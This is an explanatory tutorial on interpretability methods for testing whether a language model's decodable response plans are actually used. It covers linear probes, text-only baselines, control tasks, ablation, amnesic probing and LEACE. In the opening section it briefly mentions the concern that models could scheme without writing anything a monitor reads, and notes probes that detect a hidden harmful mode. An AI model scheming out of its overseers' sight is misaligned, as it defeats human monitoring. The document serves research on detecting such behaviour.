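# How to tell whether a language model uses a response plan that can be read from its activations

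## What a response plan is, and why reading one out does not show it is used

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It produces no draft, apart from any reasoning it writes out first. Yet researchers can use the numbers a model has computed just before it begins to write to predict, better than chance, how long the reply will be, which answer it will reach, or which word will end the next line of a poem. These are response attributes, meaning properties of the whole reply or of some later part of it.

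If an attribute of a later part of a model's reply can be predicted from its activations, there are two possible explanations. The model may have a response plan, which is an internal representation of that later part that causes the model to write it and, on a stricter definition, also shapes the words leading up to it. Or the activations may contain an unused correlate, which is information that correlates with the attribute but that the model does not rely on to produce it.

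A detector needs only a correlation, so it can work whether or not the model uses what is read from its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes simple linear detectors that picked out a model's hidden harmful mode almost perfectly. Whether the model uses the information does matter for other purposes. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) worry about models that could scheme without writing down anything a monitor might read. Addressing that concern requires knowing whether the model acts on what it represents.

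### Hidden states and attention

Training teaches a language model to predict each token from the ones before it. To generate text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

Inside the model, every token position carries a vector, a list of numbers, which the layers revise one after another. The vector at position i after layer ℓ is a hidden state, written h(ℓ, i); researchers also call it a residual-stream activation. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, give the dimensions of some open models: Gemma-3-27B, from Google, has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers in each state. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does two additions:

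h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, but never from later ones to earlier ones. An attention head computes a "query" at the current position, and a "key" and a "value" at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its value gets, and the head adds the weighted sum of values to the current state. Because layers add to the state instead of replacing it, old content tends to stay there after the model stops using it.

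Because of these mechanics, a hidden state at the end of the prompt can affect the later reply in only two ways. It can influence the choice of the next token, which then becomes part of the text, or attention heads at later positions can read it. The state after the last layer can affect the reply only in the first way, because only the final step that turns states into token probabilities takes it as input. A probe may well decode the reply's length from that state, even though no later position reads it.

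### What a linear probe computes

A probe is a small classifier or regression that an experimenter trains on hidden states while the language model stays fixed. To probe for reply length, the experimenter runs the model on many prompts, saves the hidden state at the last prompt token each time, lets the model finish and counts the tokens. Fitting then finds a weight vector w and a constant b such that

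w·h + b

comes as close as possible to the count. The dot product multiplies each number in the state by its weight and adds up the results. With an imaginary state of three numbers (2, −1, 0.5), weights (30, 10, 40) and b = 50, the prediction is 60 − 10 + 20 + 50 = 120 tokens. If the attribute is a category, such as which of four answers the model will give, each category gets its own row of weights, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When the probe beats proper baselines on prompts it has not met before, the attribute is decodable from the states.

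The probe's weight vector is a direction in the space of states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it. Fitting selects that direction because it predicts the label. The procedure doesn't involve the later layers and positions, where any use of the information would have to happen.

### Why decodability is not use

Whether something can be decoded from a state depends on the outside reader as well as the state. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, but that would be no evidence that the pond represents the word. On the mainstream philosophical theories they draw on, an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way relevant to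 the task, and can misrepresent the feature. Standard probing tests only whether the pattern carries the information.

Hanna and Ameisen give the counterexample of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict 12 from the model's state at 4, four places earlier, because the current number determines all later ones. But the model only has to add two each time and doesn't need 12 until it has printed 10, so its future tokens are predictable even though it plans nothing. On these grounds, Hanna and Ameisen object to *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong et al., 2025), which treats successful probing of a prompt as evidence of planning. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap in real models on a fact-checking task with truthful and deceptive answers, where many of the features a probe weights are readouts that do not drive the behaviour.

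### Three sources of unused correlates

The simplest reason a probe can predict an attribute of the response is that the prompt already determines it. "Answer yes or no" leads to a short reply and "write a long essay" to a long one, and the different instructions also produce different activations at the end of the prompt. A probe for length may in effect be detecting the instruction. The model can produce a reply of the right length without using those activations, because it can attend to the words of the instruction at every later step. The prompt is then a common cause of the activations and the reply, and showing that the activations also influence the reply requires a further argument.

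Attention can also copy prompt information to a position where no later computation uses it. Ma and Rui raise this possibility about their own probes, which predict a couplet's upcoming rhyme from activations at the line break between its two lines. If heads at the line break attend strongly to the rhyme word just before it, the state there will encode the rhyme whether or not the model uses it later.

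Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, give one reason why training can leave a model with copies of information it does not use. A model applies the same parameters at every position, so a circuit that training builds for one position also runs at others where it does not help. The paper calls this circuit sharing. The authors studied a small network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network's internal states encode even squares that do not affect the next legal move. The authors retraced the training run and measured how much each source contributed to the development of each feature. For the irrelevant squares, the contribution from predicting the next move was indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −4.69 to 2.74), while circuit sharing contributed between 2.93 and 9.91. Usefulness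 at later positions contributed a smaller amount, 0.55 to 3.05, so these features did have some use.

Alternatively, the state may encode only the word the model is about to write. A reply that opens with "Unfortunately" tends to go differently from one that opens with "Sure", so a state that encodes only the opening word will still predict a good deal about the rest. In this case the model does use the state, but to choose the next word. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) uses the term "breadcrumbs" for features that help with the current prediction and turn out to help with later ones too. The rival hypothesis is pre-caching, where the model computes something it doesn't need for the current prediction because it will help with later ones.

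To separate the two explanations, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models by blocking the training signal that normally runs from errors at later positions back to earlier states. They first used an artificial task in which each answer required the sum of ten sines, one for each of the ten preceding inputs. Ordinary models reached a loss of 0.0074, while myopic models stayed at 1.26, no better than always answering zero. On ordinary text, myopic models the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, did only slightly worse than ordinary ones, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. The gap was no longer negligible for the larger Pythia, with 2.8 billion parameters.

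Rofin and colleagues add evidence from the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The features that mattered most for later positions, relative to the next one, contributed less than other features to a probe predicting tokens up to five places ahead. They take this as strong support for breadcrumbs over implicit planning. Because they tested one small model over a short distance, I would not extend this conclusion to replies of several hundred tokens.

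Pre-caching would not be a plan in any case. The sine of an input is a value used in a later calculation, and a model can store that value without having selected an outcome.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Distinguishing a plan from a correlate requires an intervention. Let Z be the representation and Y the response attribute. A probe works because P(Y | Z = z), the distribution of Y among runs where Z has the value z, changes with z. Z has a causal effect on Y if P(Y | do(Z = z)) changes with z. This is the distribution of Y when an experimenter sets Z to z, regardless of the value the prompt would have produced, and lets the model continue. If Z and Y are related only because the prompt influences both, Z still predicts Y, but setting Z does not change the distribution of Y.

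A representation Z is necessary for a behaviour if removing Z makes the behaviour fail or change. For a prompt x that normally leads to y, P(Y = y | x, do(remove Z)) falls well below P(Y = y | x). Z is sufficient if setting it to another value produces the corresponding behaviour. If z′ corresponds to the outcome y′, then P(Y = y′ | x, do(Z = z′)) rises well above P(Y = y′ | x).

Removing a representation and checking whether the output changes does not by itself show whether the model used it as a plan. A model that stores a rhyme in two places may still rhyme after losing either copy, which is why Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance after a removal does not prove the information was unused. A removal can also disrupt the output when the removed part did not determine its content, just as cutting a radio's power cord stops the music even though the cord does not determine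 which song plays.

The notation do(Z = z) is defined inside a mathematical model, so someone also has to decide which real action counts as carrying it out (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025, *What is causal about causal models and representations?*). The paper illustrates the problem with a dialogue in which one speaker accepts an experiment as the proper intervention only when its outcome matches the prediction, so no experiment could ever refute the theory. With hidden states, the candidate actions include zeroing a direction and pasting in a value from another run, and each disturbs other information to a different degree. An experimenter who dismisses every failed removal as botched and accepts every success as clean has likewise ruled out any result that could count against the theory. It helps to fix the operation and its controls beforehand.

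### What counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen build their definition out of causal claims. Given an input of n tokens, a model engages in latent planning if it has a representation of a token or concept t that meets both of these conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output t at some position n + k, with k > 1.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to output a context that licenses t, meaning words into which t fits.

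Requiring k > 1 rules out a state that only holds the next word. A model might continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". If a representation of "accountant" causes the model to write "an", the model has worked back from its goal and meets the backward condition. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But backward planning also requires the representation to cause the "is", which is unlikely because "is" can be predicted without knowing the capital.

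Ma and Rui define two terms for couplets, each of which applies to a particular position and layer. A position and layer hold a *planning-compatible representation* if a probe decodes the upcoming rhyme word substantially better at that position than at others. They form a *causally active planning site* if replacing the hidden state there with one from a run aimed at a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme. Many of the models they tested have a planning-compatible representation at the line break, but only one has a causally active planning site there.

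A planning-compatible representation is defined by decoding, and all three sources of unused correlates can produce one. The definition of an active site comes close to forward planning, but it requires only a sufficiency test and doesn't cover the words in between, so a model could meet it and fail Hanna and Ameisen's backward condition. Read literally, the definition also includes the position of the rhyme word in the prompt, where swapping the state is much like editing the prompt. The line break is a more informative place to test because it has no rhyme of its own.

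Other authors use the word "plan" more loosely or avoid it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) bases its claim of a "short-horizon plan" on mutual information, which here measures how much information a model's computation before the output carries about the coming tokens. Pal and colleagues, who decoded future tokens from hidden states in 2023, did not call the result planning, and Wu and colleagues mostly use "pre-caching" and "breadcrumbs". The caution is justified because "plan" implies a goal and steps chosen to reach it, and decoding a future token is at most evidence of the goal.

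### The order of the tests

The first step is to check the probe, because if it relies on some quirk of the prompts, every intervention built on it will be misleading. Removing the information then tests whether it is necessary. Swapping in a state from a donor run that leads to a different outcome tests whether it is sufficient. Steering, which adds a chosen vector to the hidden states during generation, tests whether a single direction can have the same effect. These tests can't settle whether the model plans backward unless someone also examines the words it writes on the way to its goal. The last step is to combine the results, which do not always agree.

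## Checking what a probe has found before intervening

An experimenter has to find out what a probe's score depends on before using its direction for anything. Suppose a probe trained to predict reply length has only learned to tell prompts containing the word "essay" from other prompts. Removing its direction from the hidden states would then remove a trace of that word and leave any representation of length intact. If the replies stayed as long as before, that wouldn't be evidence that the model ignores its information about length. A change in length would be no easier to interpret.

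### A study of whole replies

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to predict six attributes of a reply from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They used four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters (from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families) and the base model behind each, which has not had the training that makes it an assistant. The attributes fall into three groups:

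- **Structure:** the number of tokens in the reply, and the number of steps in a maths solution.
- **Content:** which of four animals appears in a story, and which of five options the model picks after explaining its reasoning.
- **Behaviour:** whether the answer to a hard multiple-choice question will be correct, and whether the model's stance on a statement will match the facts.

The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. Each task had probes of eleven widths, from 1 to 1,024 units, at every layer of the model, and the reported test score came from the best combination of width and layer. The labels came from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

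The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual response length (1 means a perfect ranking) was 0.85 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and 0.57 for its base model. Probes beat chance on all four classification tasks in both base and chat models. Dong and colleagues infer that fine-tuning especially strengthens the structure attributes, although the two Qwen2 models scored about the same on the number of steps (0.82 for chat and 0.84 for base). Probes read structure best in the middle layers, content best in the later layers, and behaviour about equally well in all layers after the first few.

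In the same paper's comparison of chat models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, probes for reply length and animal choice scored higher on larger models within a family, but size did not predict scores across families. During generation, probe accuracy for the animal and for answer correctness started high, fell in the middle of the reply and rose again near the end. When asked to estimate their own reply length or animal in advance, the models were far less accurate than the probes.

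Dong and colleagues count successful probing as planning, so they conclude that models plan at least part of their reply while reading the prompt. They leave causal tests to future work. Hanna and Ameisen later ran one on the animal task, and the model's choice of animal usually didn't change.

The paper includes two of the controls described below, a constant baseline and transfer to a second dataset. Its prompts guard against only some of the shortcuts based on the reply's first word.

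### Baselines without hidden states

The easiest baseline to beat is a constant guess. For categories this is the most common label, and for lengths it is the median, since no other constant has a smaller average absolute error. *How Much is Left?* (2026) compares its remaining-length probes with the median. Beating a constant guess shows that a probe's score doesn't come only from lopsided labels. If 80% of replies are "yes", a probe can be right 80% of the time without extracting anything from the activations.

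For future words, the equivalent baseline is a guess based on word frequencies. Ma and Rui compared probes on general text with this baseline and found that the probes no longer clearly beat it eight tokens ahead. Such probes therefore wouldn't find a signal like the rhyme signal in their couplets in just any text.

Dong and colleagues balanced their classes, so chance accuracy is 25% for the animals and 20% for the five options. For length, they report correlations, which a probe cannot produce by always guessing the same length. But predictions that correlate highly with the true lengths can still be off by many tokens.

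A probe can beat a constant prediction just by recognising the kind of prompt, if the prompt determines the attribute. To check for this, an experimenter trains a second predictor on the prompt's text alone, using the same training and test split.

In an invented example, half the prompts end in "answer in one sentence" and get replies averaging 40 tokens, all under 140. The other half end in "explain in detail" and get replies averaging 240 tokens, all over 140. Guessing 140 for every reply gives an average error of 100 tokens. A hidden-state probe has an average error of 25, but guessing 40 or 240 based only on the instruction gives an error of 30. The probe beats the constant guess by 75 tokens and the instruction-based guess by only 5, so nearly all of its success could come from detecting the instruction.

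*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 stories from four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters. Probes on the hidden states at the end of each story event predicted the kind of change that later events would bring (in a character's mind, in a relationship or in the outside world). In every model, the probes beat a constant guess for at least four events ahead. For comparison, the researchers also trained predictors on the text so far, converted to vectors by a separate embedding model. The hidden states reliably beat the better of two such text baselines only for the next event, and even there most of their advantage over the constant guess disappeared. In Gemma, the gain in average precision (a score for ranking the true cases first) was 0.282 over the constant guess but only 0.081 over the text baseline.

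Baselines that need less compute are useful too. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives rare words more weight. The probes outperformed TF-IDF across most layers in three of the five models.

A text-only baseline has a limit in principle. The state h at the end of a prompt is a fixed function of the prompt x, so it cannot contain information about the reply Y that the prompt lacks:

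I(h; Y) ≤ I(x; Y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A good enough reader of the text could always match the probe. The comparison therefore measures whether the model has already put the information into a form that a small probe can extract and the chosen text reader cannot. It is only weak evidence if the probe beats a weak text reader. The model may still use the state even if the probe loses to a strong one.

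Dong and colleagues report no text-only baseline, so the correlation of 0.85 for length may mostly reflect how easy it is to tell requests for long answers from requests for short ones. They argue that the rise in scores through the layers points to learned computation rather than simple statistical correlations. But a probe that detects only the type of request could show the same rise, because the model also has to compute that type over several layers.

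### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A flexible probe can also do well by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced selectivity to measure this, defined as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. The real task was to predict parts of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising which word goes with which tag.

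| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the wide network could have scored nearly as well on arbitrary ones. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

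Shuffling the labels is a different check from a control task. Shuffling breaks the link between states and labels, so accuracy on new examples should drop to chance. If it doesn't, something in the data or the scoring is leaking the labels. A control task needs something that recurs between training and test examples, such as words. Whole prompts usually don't recur, so giving each one a random label would teach the probe nothing it could apply to new prompts.

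*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position in the chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching in a state from a written chain will succeed. Success is more common for states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control measures how well a probe can do this by giving all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the paper's main layers beat this shuffle. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, their average lead was 0.284 with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). A similar control for probes of reply attributes could give all requests of the same topic or type the same random label.

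Training a probe on randomly reassigned answers can reveal that a high score is misleading. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, trained probes to recover the answers to simple word tasks. When the task was to name an object's colour, the correct answer was among the probe's ten best guesses in 82% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. The control probes scored 88% to 99%, because there are so few common colours that a probe can succeed while ignoring its input.

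However, low selectivity does not always mean that the probe learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unnatural because they give each word a fixed random tag. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the prompt-based method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective method tested, but another test in the paper indicated the opposite.

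Dong and colleagues ran neither a shuffle nor a control task. Pure memorisation is less likely because they tested on new prompts and accuracy levelled off at between 8 and 32 hidden units, depending on the attribute. A probe could still have learned which topics tend to go with which label.

### How much a single reply can vary

Chat software usually samples from the token probabilities, so the same prompt can produce replies of different lengths. The random draws happen after the model has computed the state at the end of the prompt. No probe on that state can predict them, which puts a ceiling on its score. For a numerical attribute Y, the variance splits into a part between prompts and a part within them:

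Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | x]) + E[Var(Y | x)]

The largest share of variance that any probe can explain is

R²max = Var(E[Y | x]) / Var(Y)

To estimate the ceiling, the highest score a probe could be expected to reach, an experimenter generates several replies to each prompt. For example, if the variance between prompts is 6,000 and the average variance within a prompt is 4,000, the ceiling is 6,000 out of 10,000, or 0.6. A probe that explains 0.54 of the variance has found nine tenths of what was predictable, although the score alone looks mediocre. If the probe predicts a category, the ceiling on its accuracy is the probability of the most likely category, averaged over prompts. A score clearly above the ceiling points to a mistake, such as reading the state after the reply has begun.

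Greedy decoding hides this variation because it gives each prompt only one reply. In the animal task, a prompt gets the label "fox" whether sampling would produce a fox in 95% of stories or in 35%. A probe may therefore be detecting a slight lean towards foxes rather than a settled choice. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that greedy labels may miss such differences, and suggest averaging the attribute over, say, ten samples or training probes to predict its whole distribution.

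### Competing targets and transfer

If the reply's first word correlates with the attribute, the probe may be detecting only that word. Researchers can address this by training the same kind of probe at the same positions to predict the first word instead. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) make a similar comparison between the option a model is about to mention and its final answer. They find that which one is easier to decode depends on the set-up.

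Each target needs its own chance level. Suppose there are five options and the experimenter selects positions where the next option mentioned is not the final answer. Guessing the final answer at random succeeds one time in five. But information about the final answer alone is enough to predict the next mention correctly one time in four, because it rules out one of the five options. Han and colleagues use one in four as the chance level for the next mention.

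Dong and colleagues recognise this problem and give the example of a model that answers yes or no in French or English, where a probe could tell "oui" from "yes" just by detecting the language. To avoid it, they ask for an explanation before the answer in their multiple-choice prompts, and they drop stories that name the animal in the first two words. The opening words then don't state the attribute, but they can still correlate with it. A story that begins "Deep in the forest" is more likely to be about a fox than a shark. A second probe for the opening words would show how much this matters. The prompts for the length task have no such safeguard.

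Testing a probe on a different dataset helps guard against quirks of the training prompts, and the authors did this. When they trained on one set of prompts and tested on another, the Spearman correlation of the length probe fell from 0.85 to 0.64 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and from 0.57 to 0.30 for its base model. For the number of steps, the correlation fell to 0.66 for both models. The probes clearly learned something that carries over, but a detector of requests for long answers would also carry over, since people ask for essays and lists in both datasets. Ruling that out would require testing the text-only baseline on the same transfer and finding that it does worse.

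### When a probe finds nothing

When a probe scores at chance, the information may be absent or the probe may be unable to detect it. To tell which, an experimenter can plant a signal of known strength in the states and retrain the probe. Han and colleagues did this on a synthetic reasoning task where chance was 0.186, adding a vector for the correct answer to each state. Their probe for the final answer scored 0.221 without the vector, 0.975 with it at full strength, 0.317 at a tenth of full strength, and 0.249 at 0.03 of full strength. The probe could therefore detect quite weak signals of this kind. But the model's own signal might take another form, and on a second task the probe missed the planted signal at a tenth of full strength.

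The same authors used planted signals to decide whether a test's result was worth interpreting. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, their first probe failed to recover the planted answer, apparently because the texts of the options were too similar, so they recorded the attempt as uninformative. They then replaced the option texts with four fixed codes, one per answer position, and the probe recovered a code planted at a tenth of full strength in 88% of cases. They tested the unaltered states only after this check, and the probe scored 0.266 against a chance level of 0.25.

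Dong and colleagues need this control less because they report success on every attribute. It is still relevant to their claim that planning weakens in the middle of a reply, which they base on a drop in probe accuracy. They used probes already trained on states from the end of the prompt and from replies cut off several tokens before the key word. If few of those cuts fell in the middle of a reply, accuracy may have dropped because the model encodes the attribute differently there. Training separate probes at each position, and checking them with planted signals, could settle this.

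A probe can also fail to train. When Han and colleagues moved to a larger probe that reads all earlier positions through attention, only 2 of 12 probes for the next mention reduced their training loss on the synthetic task with Qwen3.5-4B. A much smaller probe had read the next mention with 97% accuracy on the same task and model, though under different conditions. The failed probes had not learned to use their input, so their accuracy would not have been evidence about the model's states, and they were not scored.

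Training loss distinguishes this case from memorisation. In another test by the same group, the probes did train. Making them larger raised training accuracy for the final answer from 0.300 to 0.959, but accuracy on new examples stayed near chance.

A probe can also score poorly because it is hard to train. *Internal Planning in Language Models* describes, in an appendix, probes that gave no clear results beyond the next token, and attributes this to the difficulty of training probes when inputs and targets are both very large. The paper's main method instead compresses the states into short codes and measures the mutual information between them.

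### Vectors that work but cannot be read

Nadaf shows that a vector can control a model's answer even where standard decoders fail to find that answer in the hidden states. The experiments cover twelve word tasks, such as naming a country's capital, on six models with seven to nine billion parameters. For each task, Nadaf averaged the hidden states over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without them. Researchers call this difference-of-means direction a function vector here. Nadaf then added the vector to the hidden state of a prompt without examples.

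The main decoder was the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to a state from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. It succeeded if the right token was among the top ten in more than 10% of cases, and steering succeeded if more than 10% of the answers were right. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, both methods succeeded in 58 and both failed in one. In three, the lens succeeded but steering failed. In the other ten, steering succeeded but the lens failed at every layer. With the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, steering with the vector for capitals produced 88% correct answers, while the lens's success rate never exceeded 5.6%.

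A trained probe, checked against a control task, recovered the answer in five of those ten cases. For the first letter of a word in the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, the probe reached 91%, compared with 8% for the lens and 35% for the control. No decoder tried could recover the answer in the other five cases, although a larger probe might.

Decoding the vectors directly gives incoherent tokens, even when they steer the model with over 90% accuracy. Nadaf's explanation is that the vectors carry an instruction, such as "name the capital", rather than the answer. They work best in early layers, and later layers turn the instruction into an answer.

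The comparison has a weakness, because the decoders were applied to states without the added vector. At the last layer the logit lens gives the model's own prediction, so 5.6% there means that the unsteered model rarely ranked the expected token in its top ten. The states may not have contained the answer until the vector was added. When Nadaf applied the lens to steered states, the results differed between models. Readability rose from 1% to 92% for object colours in Mistral's chat version, but stayed below 8% for capitals in Llama's base version.

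A failed probe for a response plan is not enough reason to skip an intervention, because a state might carry an instruction that leads the model to a particular ending without encoding that ending in a form the probe can read. Successful steering also doesn't show that the vector represents the ending, since the same vector for capitals leads to "Paris" after France and "Rome" after Italy.

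## Removing the information: ablation and amnesic probing

To test whether a representation is necessary, an experimenter removes it from the model's activations, runs the model on the altered activations, and compares the replies with those of the intact model. The experimenter also needs to remove something else as a control, because almost any change to a network's activations changes its output somewhat.

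### What takes the place of the removed value

A hidden state cannot have a gap in it, so every ablation replaces the old value with another. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the average over many prompts, and resample ablation uses the value from another prompt, chosen at random.

Suppose one number in the state always lies between 4 and 6. Setting it to zero gives later layers a value they never normally receive, which may ruin the output even if those layers don't use the differences between 4 and 6. Replacing it with its average, 5, removes its information about the prompt while keeping it in the normal range. But replacing thousands of numbers with their averages at once can create a combination that no real prompt produces. Resampling avoids this by replacing the whole state with one from another prompt, but each run then carries that prompt's information, so the experimenter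 has to average over many runs.

An experimenter can also remove a single direction and leave the rest of the state alone. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction and μ is the average state, the mean version is

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·u)u

The formula subtracts the state's deviation from the average state μ along u. If μ has a component of 5 along u and this state has a component of 7, the formula subtracts 2u. Leaving out μ gives zero ablation, which subtracts 7u. Replacing μ with the state from a random prompt gives resample ablation.

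If the model uses the direction to set reply length, mean ablation should make long replies shorter and short replies longer, because it gives every prompt the average value along that direction. If all the replies get shorter, general damage to the model is the likelier explanation.

### Amnesic probing

Removing one direction usually leaves some of the information behind. As Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, point out, a new classifier can often still recover the attribute from what remains. Their answer was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which keeps removing directions until linear classifiers fail. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned it into a test of use:

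1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the hidden states.
2. Project the states onto the classifier's nullspace. This removes the directions the classifier reads, so it now gives every state the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected states and repeat, until the latest one does no better than guessing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the model on the projected states and measure its behaviour.
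5. Do the same after removing equally many random directions. If that hurts as much, there is no evidence that the model used the attribute.
6. Give the attribute's true value back and see whether the behaviour recovers. For this selectivity control, Elazar and colleagues attached a vector for the correct label to each state and trained the later part of the model to use it.

"Amnesic Probing" applied the test to BERT, an early Google model that predicts words from the text on both sides. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it was right 94% of the time. The table shows the effect of removing six grammatical and semantic properties from its final states.

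| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) | With property restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
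| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Probe accuracy did not track importance (Spearman correlation 0.085, p = 0.87), although six properties are too few to rely much on this correlation. The mismatch is clear for phrase boundaries. A probe found them with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries only in earlier layers.

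Errors that match the removed information are better evidence that the model used it than a drop in accuracy alone. When BERT could not see the word it was predicting, removing information about the coarse part of speech cut its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Where it had predicted "and", it now predicted "rotate".

The result for grammatical relations is much weaker, because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional states did nearly as much harm as the targeted removal.

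### Erasing an attribute in one step

A small example shows why INLP removes so much. In this example, the state is two numbers, both averaging zero. The first is L + N, where L is a length signal and N is unrelated information, such as the topic. The second is N alone. The best linear probe recovers L by subtracting the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1).

With L = 2 and N = 1, the state is (3, 1), and removing the probe's direction leaves (2, 2). Both numbers equal N + L/2, so a new classifier can still partly read the length. A second round of projection leaves (0, 0), which deletes both the length and the topic.

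Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a formula that avoids the repetition. They proved that no linear probe can beat a constant guess exactly when every number in the state has zero covariance with the attribute. For categories, this means that all classes have the same average state. Of all the linear edits that achieve this (including those that add a constant), LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) changes the states least. For a single attribute, their formula reduces to

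h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·c)] c

Here c lists the covariance between each number in the state and the attribute, and w lists the weights of the best least-squares probe. The edit subtracts from each number the part that the probe's reading predicts. In the example, it turns (3, 1) into (1, 1), which removes L and keeps N.

Mean projection is a simpler alternative to INLP that removes the difference-of-means direction for each class. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) that, for an attribute with two values, one such projection stopped linear classifiers from predicting the attribute about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed the rest of the space less.

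The choice of removal method can reverse the conclusion drawn from an amnesic probe. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT experiment with all three methods. Each cell gives word accuracy after targeted removal, then after the matching random removal. Accuracy before removal was 94.1%.

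| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the test gave no evidence that the model uses those two. Mean projection and LEACE gave evidence that it uses all three. But removing grammatical relations appeared to lower performance by 15 points with mean projection and by 7 with LEACE, even though probes recovered this information equally poorly after both. The size of the measured effect therefore depends partly on the removal method.

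LEACE also works for a continuous attribute such as length, with c as the covariance of the state with the token count, but the guarantee then covers only linear probes scored by squared error. A classifier might still predict whether the reply will exceed 500 tokens, because zero covariance with length does not imply zero covariance with every function of length. An experimenter can reduce this risk by erasing several versions of the attribute at once, such as the length, its logarithm and a set of length bands, though this removes a few more directions from the state.

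### When difficulty sets the length

Suppose a model estimates how difficult a question is, and its later layers make the reply longer for harder questions. The state contains the difficulty estimate d and a length readout r, both measured as deviations from the average. No later layer uses r. On ordinary prompts, the reply has 200 + 100d tokens, and r equals d because the readout is accurate. A hard question with d = r = 2 gets a 400-token reply.

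An experimenter now trains a length probe. The two numbers predict length equally well, so a probe with the usual penalty on large weights gives them equal weight, and its direction is (0.71, 0.71). Removing that direction turns (2, 2) into (0, 0), and the reply shrinks to 200 tokens. It shrinks only because the removal also deletes the difficulty estimate. Setting the length readout r alone to zero would have left the reply at 400 tokens, so the experiment wrongly suggests that the model needs the readout.

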